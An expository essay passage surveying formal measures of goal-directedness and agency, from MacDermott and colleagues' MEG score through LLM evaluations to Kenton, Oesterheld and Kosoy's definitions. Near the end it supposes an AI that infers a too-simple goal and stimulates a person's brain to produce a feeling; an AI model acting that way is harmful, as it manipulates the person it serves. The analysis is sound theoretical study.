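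The observer first chooses a decision variable and a utility function that the mouse might be maximising. In this example, the decision variable is the direction the mouse moves, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The observer then has to predict what a mouse with this goal would do. A clumsy mouse can want cheese and still fail to get it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that a mouse could attain, from −1 to +1. For each level, they take the most random policy that attains it. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. This way, they assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does.

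For a single decision, these policies all follow the Boltzmann formula and differ only in β, which measures reliability. When β is 0, the mouse is equally likely to go either way. When β is infinite, it always goes to the cheese, and when β is negative, it tends to go the wrong way.

Finally, the observer finds the policy in this family that best predicts the actual mouse, and compares it with random guessing:

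MEG = maximum over the family of: average of [ln(probability the policy gives to the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

The average is over what the mouse actually does. For the 80% mouse, the best predictor assigns a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going to the cheese, which requires β = ln 2. The mouse's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, although the paper labels this policy with its success rate, 0.8. The predictor's average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.

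MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Suppose the 80% mouse goes to the cheese in eight of ten independent choices. That exact sequence is about 7 times as likely under the best predictor as under coin tossing. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the ratio after ten choices is 1,024.

### Three properties of the score

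MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if one adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any number except zero. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. Suppose we instead fixed β at 1 and measured how well the formula predicts the mouse's behaviour. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the formula would put the chance of its doing so at 88% with payoffs of +1 and −1, and at 98% with payoffs of +2 and −2. The mouse would seem keener on the cheese only because the units had changed. MEG avoids this because the best β halves when the payoffs double.

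The score can't be negative, because the family of predictors always includes random guessing, and the best predictor does at least as well as that. It can't exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions, because a log probability is never above 0. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. A mouse that makes ten left-or-right decisions can therefore score up to 6.9, but a mouse that makes one can score only up to 0.69. A higher score in a larger maze doesn't mean that the mouse wants the cheese more, and there is no score above which something counts as having a goal.

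Lastly, a system scores 0 for any utility function whose value its decisions can't affect. If a mouse's movements don't affect the weather, all its policies do equally well at bringing about sunshine, so the family contains only random guessing. The mouse therefore scores 0 for sunshine, even in a sunny week.

### Towards the cheese or away from it?

Multiplying the utility function by −1 doesn't change the score, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the utility function that rewards getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and always avoiding the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always reaching it. But the score then indicates only that the mouse has some goal involving the cheese, not whether the goal is to get it or avoid it.

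They suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than random, for anyone who also wants it to show direction. The mouse that runs away would then score −0.69 for getting the cheese and +0.69 for avoiding it. Most people would agree that the mouse is trying to avoid the cheese, but this conclusion relies on the normative assumption that agents do better than chance at getting what they want. That assumption is very reasonable for mice, but we can't confirm it from their behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann's negated explanation fits the behaviour equally well.

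### Choosing which outcomes to consider

Observers often have no particular utility function in mind. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any utility function in some class achieves. The class could be, for example, all functions of whether the mouse gets the cheese. Because of the first property, this class contains only three functions that really differ: one that favours getting the cheese, one that favours missing it and one that is indifferent.

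The class of utility functions can't be too broad. If utility may depend on the system's own actions, every policy that never randomises gets the maximum score under Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the outcomes they consider. They note that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. If the class is too narrow and leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the system looks aimless, so a low score is weak evidence that something has no goal.

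The thermostat next to the hot lamp shows how the score depends on this choice. Suppose the room is cold every evening and the lamp is on for half of the evenings. When the lamp is on, the sensor reads 20 degrees and the boiler stays off. When the lamp is off, the boiler comes on and warms the room. If the proposed goal is a warm room, heating would achieve it every evening, but the thermostat heats on only half of them. The best predictor therefore gives heating a probability of one half every evening, and the score is 0. If the proposed goal is a sensor reading of 20, heating is necessary when the lamp is off and makes no difference when it is on. The best predictor then gives heating a probability of 1 when the lamp is off and one half when it is on, and the score is 0.35.

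MEG favours the sensor because its model policies are based on how the world really works and don't allow for false beliefs. It therefore has the same problem with illusions as charity about beliefs does.

Without the lamp, both goals score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues prove a more general result. If a decision is connected to a final outcome only through an intermediate outcome, the intermediate outcome scores at least as high as the final one. For example, if someone's work affects whether she can buy a house only through the money she earns, she will look at least as goal-directed towards money as towards the house. This lets observers find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for years, but it also means that MEG can't separate what someone wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means.

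### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares between them, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. The researchers calculated one score for the actual reward function and another for the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

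In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal agent at each size. Its score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three. They explain that reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, but this doesn't explain why the score rose to 18.9 with four squares. The other score stayed between 32 and 36 because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route well.

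With a single goal square, the neural network's best utility function scored 34.3, less than the actual reward function's 37.8. A perfect search should have found one that scored at least as high as the actual reward. As MacDermott and colleagues warn, the search can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound.

In the other experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random. Its score for the actual reward was only 2.4 when it did so 10% of the time, and 0.2 at 50%. A score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that nearly always makes the best move. A likely reason is that Boltzmann policies rarely make serious mistakes, whereas this agent's random moves are as likely to take it off the cliff as on a harmless detour. If so, the score depends heavily on whether the system's mistakes fit the pattern assumed in the formula.

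These are tiny environments, and MacDermott and colleagues say the calculation may be infeasible in large ones. It also requires running other policies in the same environment, so one can't score an animal from recordings alone. The score also covers only the situations the system encounters. For example, two almost identical agents that differ in their first move can end up in different parts of a maze and get very different scores.

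### Agent or device?

MEG compares the hypothesis of a goal with random guessing, which is easy to beat. The thermostat without the lamp gets the maximum score, although a simple rule about a switch predicts it just as well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a stronger competitor. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which has a utility function and takes the best action for it except for occasional errors. Each description gets a prior probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

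P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many possible agents or devices, so if only a very unusual device would behave as the system does, the behaviour gives little support to the device description.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as an agent is about as simple as describing it as a mechanism. AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose good moves in the board game Go without looking ahead, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and a mechanical description is mostly a long list of numbers.

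They tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they considered react only to the square in front of them and their own last move. Each agent heads for one of the balloons. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | Device (−ln probability) | Agent (−ln probability) | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
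| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Under 0.1% |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Over 99.9% |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The triangle that takes nearly twice as long as necessary still counts as an agent, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. The test gives a 92% probability that the random triangle is a device, although neither description predicts it well. The test compares only these two descriptions, so a high probability for one may just mean that the other is slightly worse.

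In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, the device description scored much better than the agent description (64.5 against 92.1, where lower is better). If the observer assumed that agents could occasionally switch goals, the agent description scored much better (30.3 against 64.5). The result therefore depended on the observer's assumptions about agents. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

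They also consider a general version in which the devices are all possible computer programs, with shorter programs more probable. But for any given goal, one of those programs computes what an agent with that goal would do and does it. The description of an agent as a device is therefore never much longer than its description as an agent, which limits how strongly behaviour can favour the agent description. They suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. Almost anything may then look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the computation the agent description uses for planning, so they propose doubling the penalty for the length of the utility function. They give no reason for doubling it rather than tripling it, and the factor could decide the result in close cases.

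### Comparing ways of producing a policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't test for any particular goal. They ask whether a policy looks like the product of optimising for something. One way to produce a policy is to pick one at random from all possible policies. Another is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A third way is the same, except that the reward function is sparse, meaning that it is close to zero almost everywhere. Doing well on a sparse reward function should require planning further ahead. They define a policy's goal-directedness as a ratio, for example

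G(policy) = P(policy | random reward function) / P(policy | random policy)

If the two methods are equally likely beforehand, this ratio equals p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy came from a reward function. Xu and Rivera can therefore train a classifier to estimate p from examples. If the classifier estimates that p is 0.8 for a policy, the policy's goal-directedness is 4.

Researchers generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions, found good policies for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. The most useful clue for a classifier telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether a policy ever stays in the same state, followed by the number of other states within reach of the states it visits. Optimised policies stayed in the same state less and kept more states within reach. These clues make sense when rewards are scattered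 at random, but they are less reliable for particular goals. For example, a cat that wants to lie in the sun will stay where it is once it has found a warm spot.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies were trained to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and others only one random token per text, as an analogue of a sparse reward. A classifier given the models' internal activations could distinguish the two kinds, even for models trained on a different set of problems. It also placed models trained on ten tokens per text in between. This is good evidence that the training method leaves a recognisable trace, but much weaker evidence about goals, because predicting one random token doesn't obviously require planning further ahead than predicting all of them.

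### Is goal-directedness an objective property?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are not a problem for MEG. In one, a mouse is in a grid without cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They object that all behaviours then count as equally directed towards the cheese. This is true, but MEG gives each of them a score of 0. In another, every route through a grid leads into a black hole, and they suggest that the verdict depends on how one models the case. But if every policy has the same expected utility, the only policy in MEG's family is random guessing, so the score is again 0.

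Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it would run the same way in each case. An experimenter can tell some of these goals apart, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread, but only if she thinks of the alternatives. They also point out that MEG models a single agent in a fixed environment. When two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become infeasible.

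Once observers agree on the decision and the outcomes to consider, they will all find that the mouse that always reaches the cheese scores higher than the one that wanders. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore go too far when they infer that a score measures only how well a system fits a modelling framework. But the observers still lack a reason to choose one set of outcomes over another, and they need one to answer the content question.

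### Language models and their capabilities

The 80% mouse might miss the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell or because it isn't very hungry, and MEG gives it 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

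In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. The researchers test how well the model can measure in a separate task, where it only has to report the height of one block. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the towers in this simulation 18 cm and the model's actual towers 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best.

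Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked similarly across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. These models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

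A model with a low score may still be pursuing other goals, since the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, for instance, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge could conflict with careful measuring. Other goals are harder to look for in a language model than in an animal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that we can safely assume animals want to eat and escape danger, and infer what they believe from what they do. Nobody has a comparable list of goals for language models, and in a conversation there is no clear line between what a model does and what it says.

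Researchers can also compare a model's actions with its internal representation of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids that it could see in full. It made an optimal move 97% of the time in 7-by-7 grids and 79% in 15-by-15 grids. The researchers also trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activations. The reconstructed maps were blurred, with the model and the goal often slightly out of place. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map.

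If the model does act on such a map, a measure like MEG, which assumes accurate knowledge of the environment, would underestimate how goal-directed it is. But some of the matches must be coincidences. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a move that is wrong on the real map can easily be right on a slightly different one. When Arghal and colleagues changed the activations in a single layer at the positions their classifier reads, the model's moves didn't change. They therefore haven't yet shown that the model acts on the map they reconstructed.

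Some of its other mistakes seem to have a different cause. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A utility function with a small bonus for keys might predict these moves better than one that rewards only reaching the goal square, although nobody had asked the model to collect keys.

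## When can a physical system be read as having beliefs and goals?

To score a mouse, MacDermott and colleagues first had to decide which of its movements counted as decisions and what goals it might have. A complete physical description of the mouse, the cheese and the room would list particles and the laws they obey, but it wouldn't specify which particles make up the mouse, which of those are its senses, or what its utility function is. Anyone who wants to define agents in physical terms has to identify all of these from that description.

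*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with cellular automata, which are toy universes made of a grid of cells. Each cell is in one of a few states, such as "live" or "dead", and a fixed rule determines the grid's next state from its present one. Someone who knows the rule and can see every cell knows all the physics of this universe, but still doesn't know which patterns are agents, where each agent ends or what it wants. Game theorists rarely face this question because their models start with a list of players and their utility functions.

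Several researchers have tried to answer this question with formal definitions, which differ in what they take as given and in how many answers they allow.

### Beliefs in the internal states

One approach is to check whether a system's internal states change as beliefs should. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor did this in 2021 for systems that only draw conclusions, and *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extended it to systems that act.

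They start with a machine already distinguished from its surroundings. At each step it receives an input, moves to a new internal state (possibly at random) and produces an output that depends only on that state. They assume that we know exactly how the machine works, which they admit is a lot to assume.

They then look for a problem that the machine could be solving. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem with a hidden state that the decision-maker can't see directly. At each step she takes an action, the state changes with some probability, and a sensor reading gives her information about it. She earns a reward that depends on the state and her action, and she aims to maximise the expected total, with later rewards counting for less.

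An interpretation map ψ links the machine to the problem. It assigns to each internal state m a set of probabilities for the hidden states, which we read as the machine's beliefs. The map has to meet two conditions. The first is that the beliefs follow Bayes' rule. If the machine is in state m, takes action a, receives reading s and moves to state m′, then for every hidden state h′

ψ(h′ | m′) = [sum over h of κ(h′, s | h, a) × ψ(h | m)] / [sum over h and h″ of κ(h″, s | h, a) × ψ(h | m)]

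where κ(h′, s | h, a) is the probability, according to the POMDP, that the hidden state changes from h to h′ and the sensor reads s. The second condition is that the machine's output in state m is always the best action for someone with the beliefs ψ(m).

A thermostat can meet both conditions. Let the hidden state be whether the room is cold or warm, and suppose the sensor is always right. The thermostat loses 1 point for each step in a cold room and 0.1 for each step the boiler runs. Heating always warms a cold room by the next step, and a warm room sometimes cools down whether or not the boiler is running. We read the thermostat as certain that the room is cold when the switch is on, and certain that the room is warm when the switch is off. A low reading turns the switch on, as Bayes' rule requires, and heating is then the best action unless later points count for very little.

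But we could also swap "cold" and "warm" throughout. The thermostat would then hate warm rooms, believe that its sensor reads low when the room is warm, and believe that the boiler cools the room. This interpretation also passes, because Biehl and Virgo require only that the beliefs be consistent with one another and with the machine's actions, not that they be true. So the hot lamp next to the sensor makes no difference. The thermostat can go on "believing" that the room is warm while it gets colder.

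The conditions exclude some interpretations. Suppose we interpret the thermostat as forming a belief about whether it is freezing outside, using a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the answer doesn't change during the evening. Starting from even odds, the thermostat should be 80% confident that it is freezing after one low reading and 94% confident after two. But its switch is in the same position in both cases, and one position can't represent two levels of confidence. The interpretation works only if we treat the thermostat as certain from the start. A machine that tosses a coin to choose between two outputs has no interpretation at all, because Bayes' rule gives the same beliefs whichever way the coin lands, and the two outputs can't each be the best action for those beliefs.

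Biehl and Virgo also describe a machine with a richer internal state, based on a decision problem from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the machine's confidence that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. At 0.5, the model predicts that the next hidden state will be 1 with probability 0.45. The first of two possible sensor readings occurs 90% of the time in hidden state 1 and 40% of the time in hidden state 2. After that reading, Bayes' rule gives 0.9 × 0.45 / (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.648, which is the state the machine moves to.

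These conditions are too easy for simple machines to satisfy. A thermostat satisfies them under a natural reading, and any machine that works without randomness satisfies them if we let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's internal state and give a reward of 1 for whatever the machine does in that state. This second reading is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation with beliefs added. The conditions are also too strict for people, who don't always take the best action or update their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. A person would satisfy them only under a strange reading like the second one.

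### Goals in outward behaviour

Biehl and Virgo's account requires knowing what happens inside the machine. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, use only what an observer could see from outside. They assume the observer knows the probability of each response the system could give to every possible sequence of inputs.

They then pair the system with an imagined environment, which receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step the environment may also register a "success", which the system can't see. They call this a teleo-environment, because it combines beliefs about the world with a goal. A system is optimal for a teleo-environment if it makes the probability of at least one success as high as possible. We may then read the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting success there. As with the thermostat,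 this reading doesn't depend on the system's real environment.

Every system has at least one reading of this kind, because all behaviour is optimal in an environment where success never happens. Even a coin-tosser can be read as wanting something it can't get. Such a reading is useless for prediction, and McGregor and colleagues also look for environments in which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. They prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) that such an environment exists exactly when the system behaves without randomness. They construct it by making success impossible after any departure from the system's actual behaviour. Random behaviour can't be the only optimal one, because if it is optimal, each of the non-random behaviours it mixes is equally good.

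This kind of uniqueness means that the goal determines a single behaviour. Given the environment, we could predict everything the system does, but many other environments would lead to the same prediction. The stone that lies still and the woman who phones the boiler repairman can both be read this way.

McGregor and colleagues also ask how the beliefs attributed to a system should change as it gains experience. Suppose that an agent needs to succeed only once and has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A brings another success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. It can't tell which environment it is in. By Bayes' rule it is probably in X, but B is the better choice because in X it has already succeeded. Choosing B raises its overall chance of success from 90% to 100%. We can describe the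 agent as updating on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet, which McGregor and colleagues call value-laden filtering. They prove that if a system is optimal for an environment at one step, it is optimal at the next step for the environment updated in this way.

We could also say the agent updates by Bayes' rule but believes it can succeed only once. Both descriptions fit everything the agent does, so we can't tell from its behaviour even how it updates its beliefs.

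The proof can fail for agents with limited abilities. In a simple version of a game-theory puzzle, a forgetful driver has to go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look alike and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns or never turns, he fails. His only optimal policy is to turn with probability one half at each junction, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Once he has passed the first junction, the best choice in the updated problem is to turn for certain, but he still turns with probability one half. McGregor and colleagues show that no beliefs updated by value-laden filtering can account for this driver's behaviour.

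Some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say they only imitate agents. McGregor and colleagues deliberately leave this question open and aim to explain in what sense a thermostat acts as if it were an agent.

McGregor and colleagues think their results call into question whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents by behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do. This seems too strong. Orseau and colleagues compared how well simple agents and simple devices predict a path, and that comparison isn't affected by the path being optimal for some contrived environment. The results do show that the comparison depends on a prior that favours simple descriptions. McGregor and colleagues' framework has no such prior, and they say it can't yet pick out the better or more natural readings. They suspect an account of limited abilities would help.

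### Rewiring the heater

Another approach is to change a system's environment and see whether its behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe fails this test because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would count as an agent, since it would change the price if it learned that customers had become less willing to pay.

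In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended 75% of the time and on the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it goes left, the chance is 30%. Going left becomes the better choice if someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, or makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will then go left.

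The example separates what happens on one occasion, such as where the mouse ends up today, from the rules behind it, such as how slippery the floor is. Kenton and colleagues call these rules mechanisms, and the mouse's policy is one of them. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the policy responds. If it does, the experimenter cuts links between the variables to find out why.

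If the mouse now gets cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up, it will no longer care how slippery the floor is, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. This test can separate means from ends, which MEG can't do. If someone works for money to buy a house, an experimenter could in principle make houses unavailable and see whether her work still responds to changes in pay. If it does, she also wants the money for some other reason, perhaps for its own sake.

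The experiment produces a diagram of the decisions and the outcomes they serve. Like MEG, the diagram doesn't show whether the system wants more or less of an outcome, because a mouse that avoids cheese would change direction when the cheese moved, just as a mouse that seeks it would.

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater has been changed so that it cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the heater on, which makes the room colder, so it leaves the heater on. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent by their definition. The woman who owns it would soon notice and turn the dial the other way. This is the clearest case so far of a formal test separating the thermostat from its owner.

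However, if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they say that a fixed policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

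It is unclear how far this should go. In the comments on the blog post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which presents the paper, someone asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A coauthor replied that the reflex would have been different had humans evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them and would include people but probably not ants. Until there is such a notion, a kidney counts as part of an agent, though a kidney stone is not an agent. That may be a reasonable way to talk about function, but it is a strange way to talk about preferences.

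The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. When the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only the readings makes the thermometer the goal. Each diagram makes some sense, and physics doesn't determine which one to use.

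The commenter's main objection was that the method needs a division between mechanisms and ordinary variables, and that nobody knows how to find this division in a physical system. The author agreed that the formalism relies on it, but pointed out that a natural division appears when the same situation repeats. The mechanisms are then whatever stays the same from round to round, and the mouse's policy is what it has settled on after many rounds. Repetition also gives a fairly clear meaning to the requirement that the mouse be "aware" of a change, which would otherwise seem to assume the kind of belief the definition was supposed to explain. Repetition helps less with decisions people make only once, such as whether to emigrate.

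Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents choose optimally after every change the experimenter makes. Another is that each agent's decisions and goals form a separate connected group in the diagram. If a person and a robot want the same outcome and both work towards it, the method counts them as a single agent. It can also miss someone who can get what she wants only by influencing how another person decides.

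### Goals of whoever might have chosen the object

Kenton and colleagues consider who actually made the thermostat. Oesterheld instead imagines that somebody chose it, and works out what that person probably wanted. He applies this to every object in a cellular automaton, where an object is any finite set of cells together with their states at a particular time. For an object s and a utility function u, which assigns a value to the whole history of the universe, Bayes' theorem gives

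P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would pick s. P(u) is the prior probability of u, and Oesterheld suggests setting it higher for simpler utility functions. P(s) is the sum of P(s | u) × P(u) over all utility functions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patch of the grid can hold 1,000 different patterns and we consider only three goals. An indifferent chooser picks any pattern with equal probability. A chooser who wants many live cells in the future picks at random among the ten patterns that produce the most, including the one we see. A third chooser wants exactly the pattern we see. Specifying that pattern takes about ten extra bits, so before we see it, this goal is about a thousand times less plausible than wanting many live cells.

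| Goal | Prior | Probability of choosing this pattern | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.001 | 8% |
| Many live cells | 0.0999 | 0.1 | 91% |
| This exact pattern | 0.0001 | 1 | 1% |

The third goal explains the pattern perfectly but loses because it is so specific. Oesterheld's formula also discounts goals that almost anything would serve. If a pattern increases disorder, for instance, this is little evidence that disorder is its goal, because almost every other pattern would increase it too.

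Oesterheld thinks the formula's probabilities are as close to the pattern's preferences as anything could be, because there is no hidden fact beyond the pattern itself about what it really wants. He wants to use them to define preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that one should satisfy preferences as far as possible. The welfare of an object in a history h is the sum over all utility functions u of P(u | s) × u(h), and the value of the history is the sum of the welfare of every object at every time. He doesn't need a separate rule about which objects count. A random clump of cells should get a high probability only for utility functions that give every history the same value, and these don't affect any choice.

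But this is only a hope, because a patch of 20 cells contains more than a million sets of cells. Most are arbitrary fragments of other things, but even a tiny probability that each has a real goal could add up. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because the sums are impossible to compute. The sums can also be infinite or depend on the order of addition. The priors are subjective, and P(s | u) requires an account of rational choice, on which decision theorists disagree. Whether many tiny preference-bearers should carry moral weight is a separate question.

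Better priors wouldn't solve another problem, which is that Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this object" as equivalent to "someone who chose this object had the goal u". The two aren't equivalent for tools. Anyone who wants to drive in nails would choose a hammer over most other objects of the same size, so the formula gives the hammer a fairly high probability of wanting to drive in nails. The rock that happens to fit the pipe would similarly get some probability of wanting to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues can exclude the rock because it doesn't adapt, but Oesterheld's formula depends only on whether the object was a good choice.

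### Scoring programs instead of objects

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, looks for agents among programs rather than physical objects. Her approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, combines hypotheses about the physical world with hypotheses about what programs output. To test whether a program is running, one compares how the world would be if the program output 0 with how it would be if it output 1. If a robot would move left in one case and right in the other, the program is running, whether on a chip or in a brain. One can use the same method to test whether one agent affects another, by checking whether a different output from the first would change the second's inputs. The method therefore serves some of the purposes that a boundary serves in the other proposals.

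Kosoy then compares possible utility functions for the program. A good candidate is simple, and few other policies would score as well on it as the program does. The smaller the share of policies that score higher on the chosen utility function, the more capable the program is as an agent.

Suppose a woman chooses between tea and coffee ten times and takes tea every time. If the candidate goal is "as much tea as possible", only her sequence of choices, out of 1,024 possible ones, does this well, and the goal is short to describe. Every sequence does at least as well as hers at "as much coffee as possible", so that candidate gets no support. Indifference gets none either, because every sequence satisfies it equally well. Two of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations therefore fail, but only because Kosoy's measure favours goals that the program is good at achieving. A goal that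 lists her ten drinks also picks out only her sequence, but it takes longer to describe than "as much tea as possible". If her choices had followed no pattern, the list might have been the best candidate, but its length would have largely cancelled the advantage of fitting so well.

A preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong goal. Someone who looks after her friends may care about them and not just about her own state of mind. But in ordinary life her actions fit both the utility function "my friends are well" and the utility function "I feel that my friends are well". If the second is simpler, it gets the higher probability, and a machine that acted on it might stimulate her brain to produce that feeling. Supporters of the approach hope that simplicity will favour the right goal, because a person's real aims may be simpler to describe than aims that include all her mistakes. Nobody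 knows which is simpler, and the shortest description of a utility function is in general impossible to compute, so a real system would need to use increasingly good guesses.

Kosoy wants to use the definition in an AI system. In her proposal, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), the AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, but also that person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and possibly distant aliens, who could have invaded. The AI then picks out its user, for example by looking for an agent that could affect it very quickly and fits a rough model of a human. Finally, it works out the user's utility function and tries to maximise it.

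The AI uses only what the user did before the AI existed, so it can't make its task easier by changing her. This precaution is sensible, but it also makes the AI ignore anything she comes to want later, unless her earlier behaviour shows that she wants to be free to change her mind. The second step relies on a model of human beings, which suggests that a general definition of agents isn't enough to identify the agent whose preferences matter.

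### One answer or many

| Proposal | What the observer has to supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Biehl and Virgo | The boundary and the internal workings | Usually many readings, sometimes none |
| McGregor and colleagues | The boundary and the complete outward behaviour | Always many readings |
| Kenton and colleagues | The variables, and whether to include the creation process | One diagram for each choice of variables |
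| Oesterheld | A prior over utility functions and a theory of rational choice | One set of probabilities for each object, given the prior |
| Kosoy | A measure of simplicity and a way of weighting policies | One ranking of utility functions for each program, given the measure |

The first two proposals allow many answers because they only rule out readings that are inconsistent with the system. The other three give one answer only after the observer makes a choice that physics doesn't determine, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. Looking inside the system, as Biehl and Virgo do, adds constraints but doesn't narrow the readings to one, as the thermostat that hates warm rooms shows.

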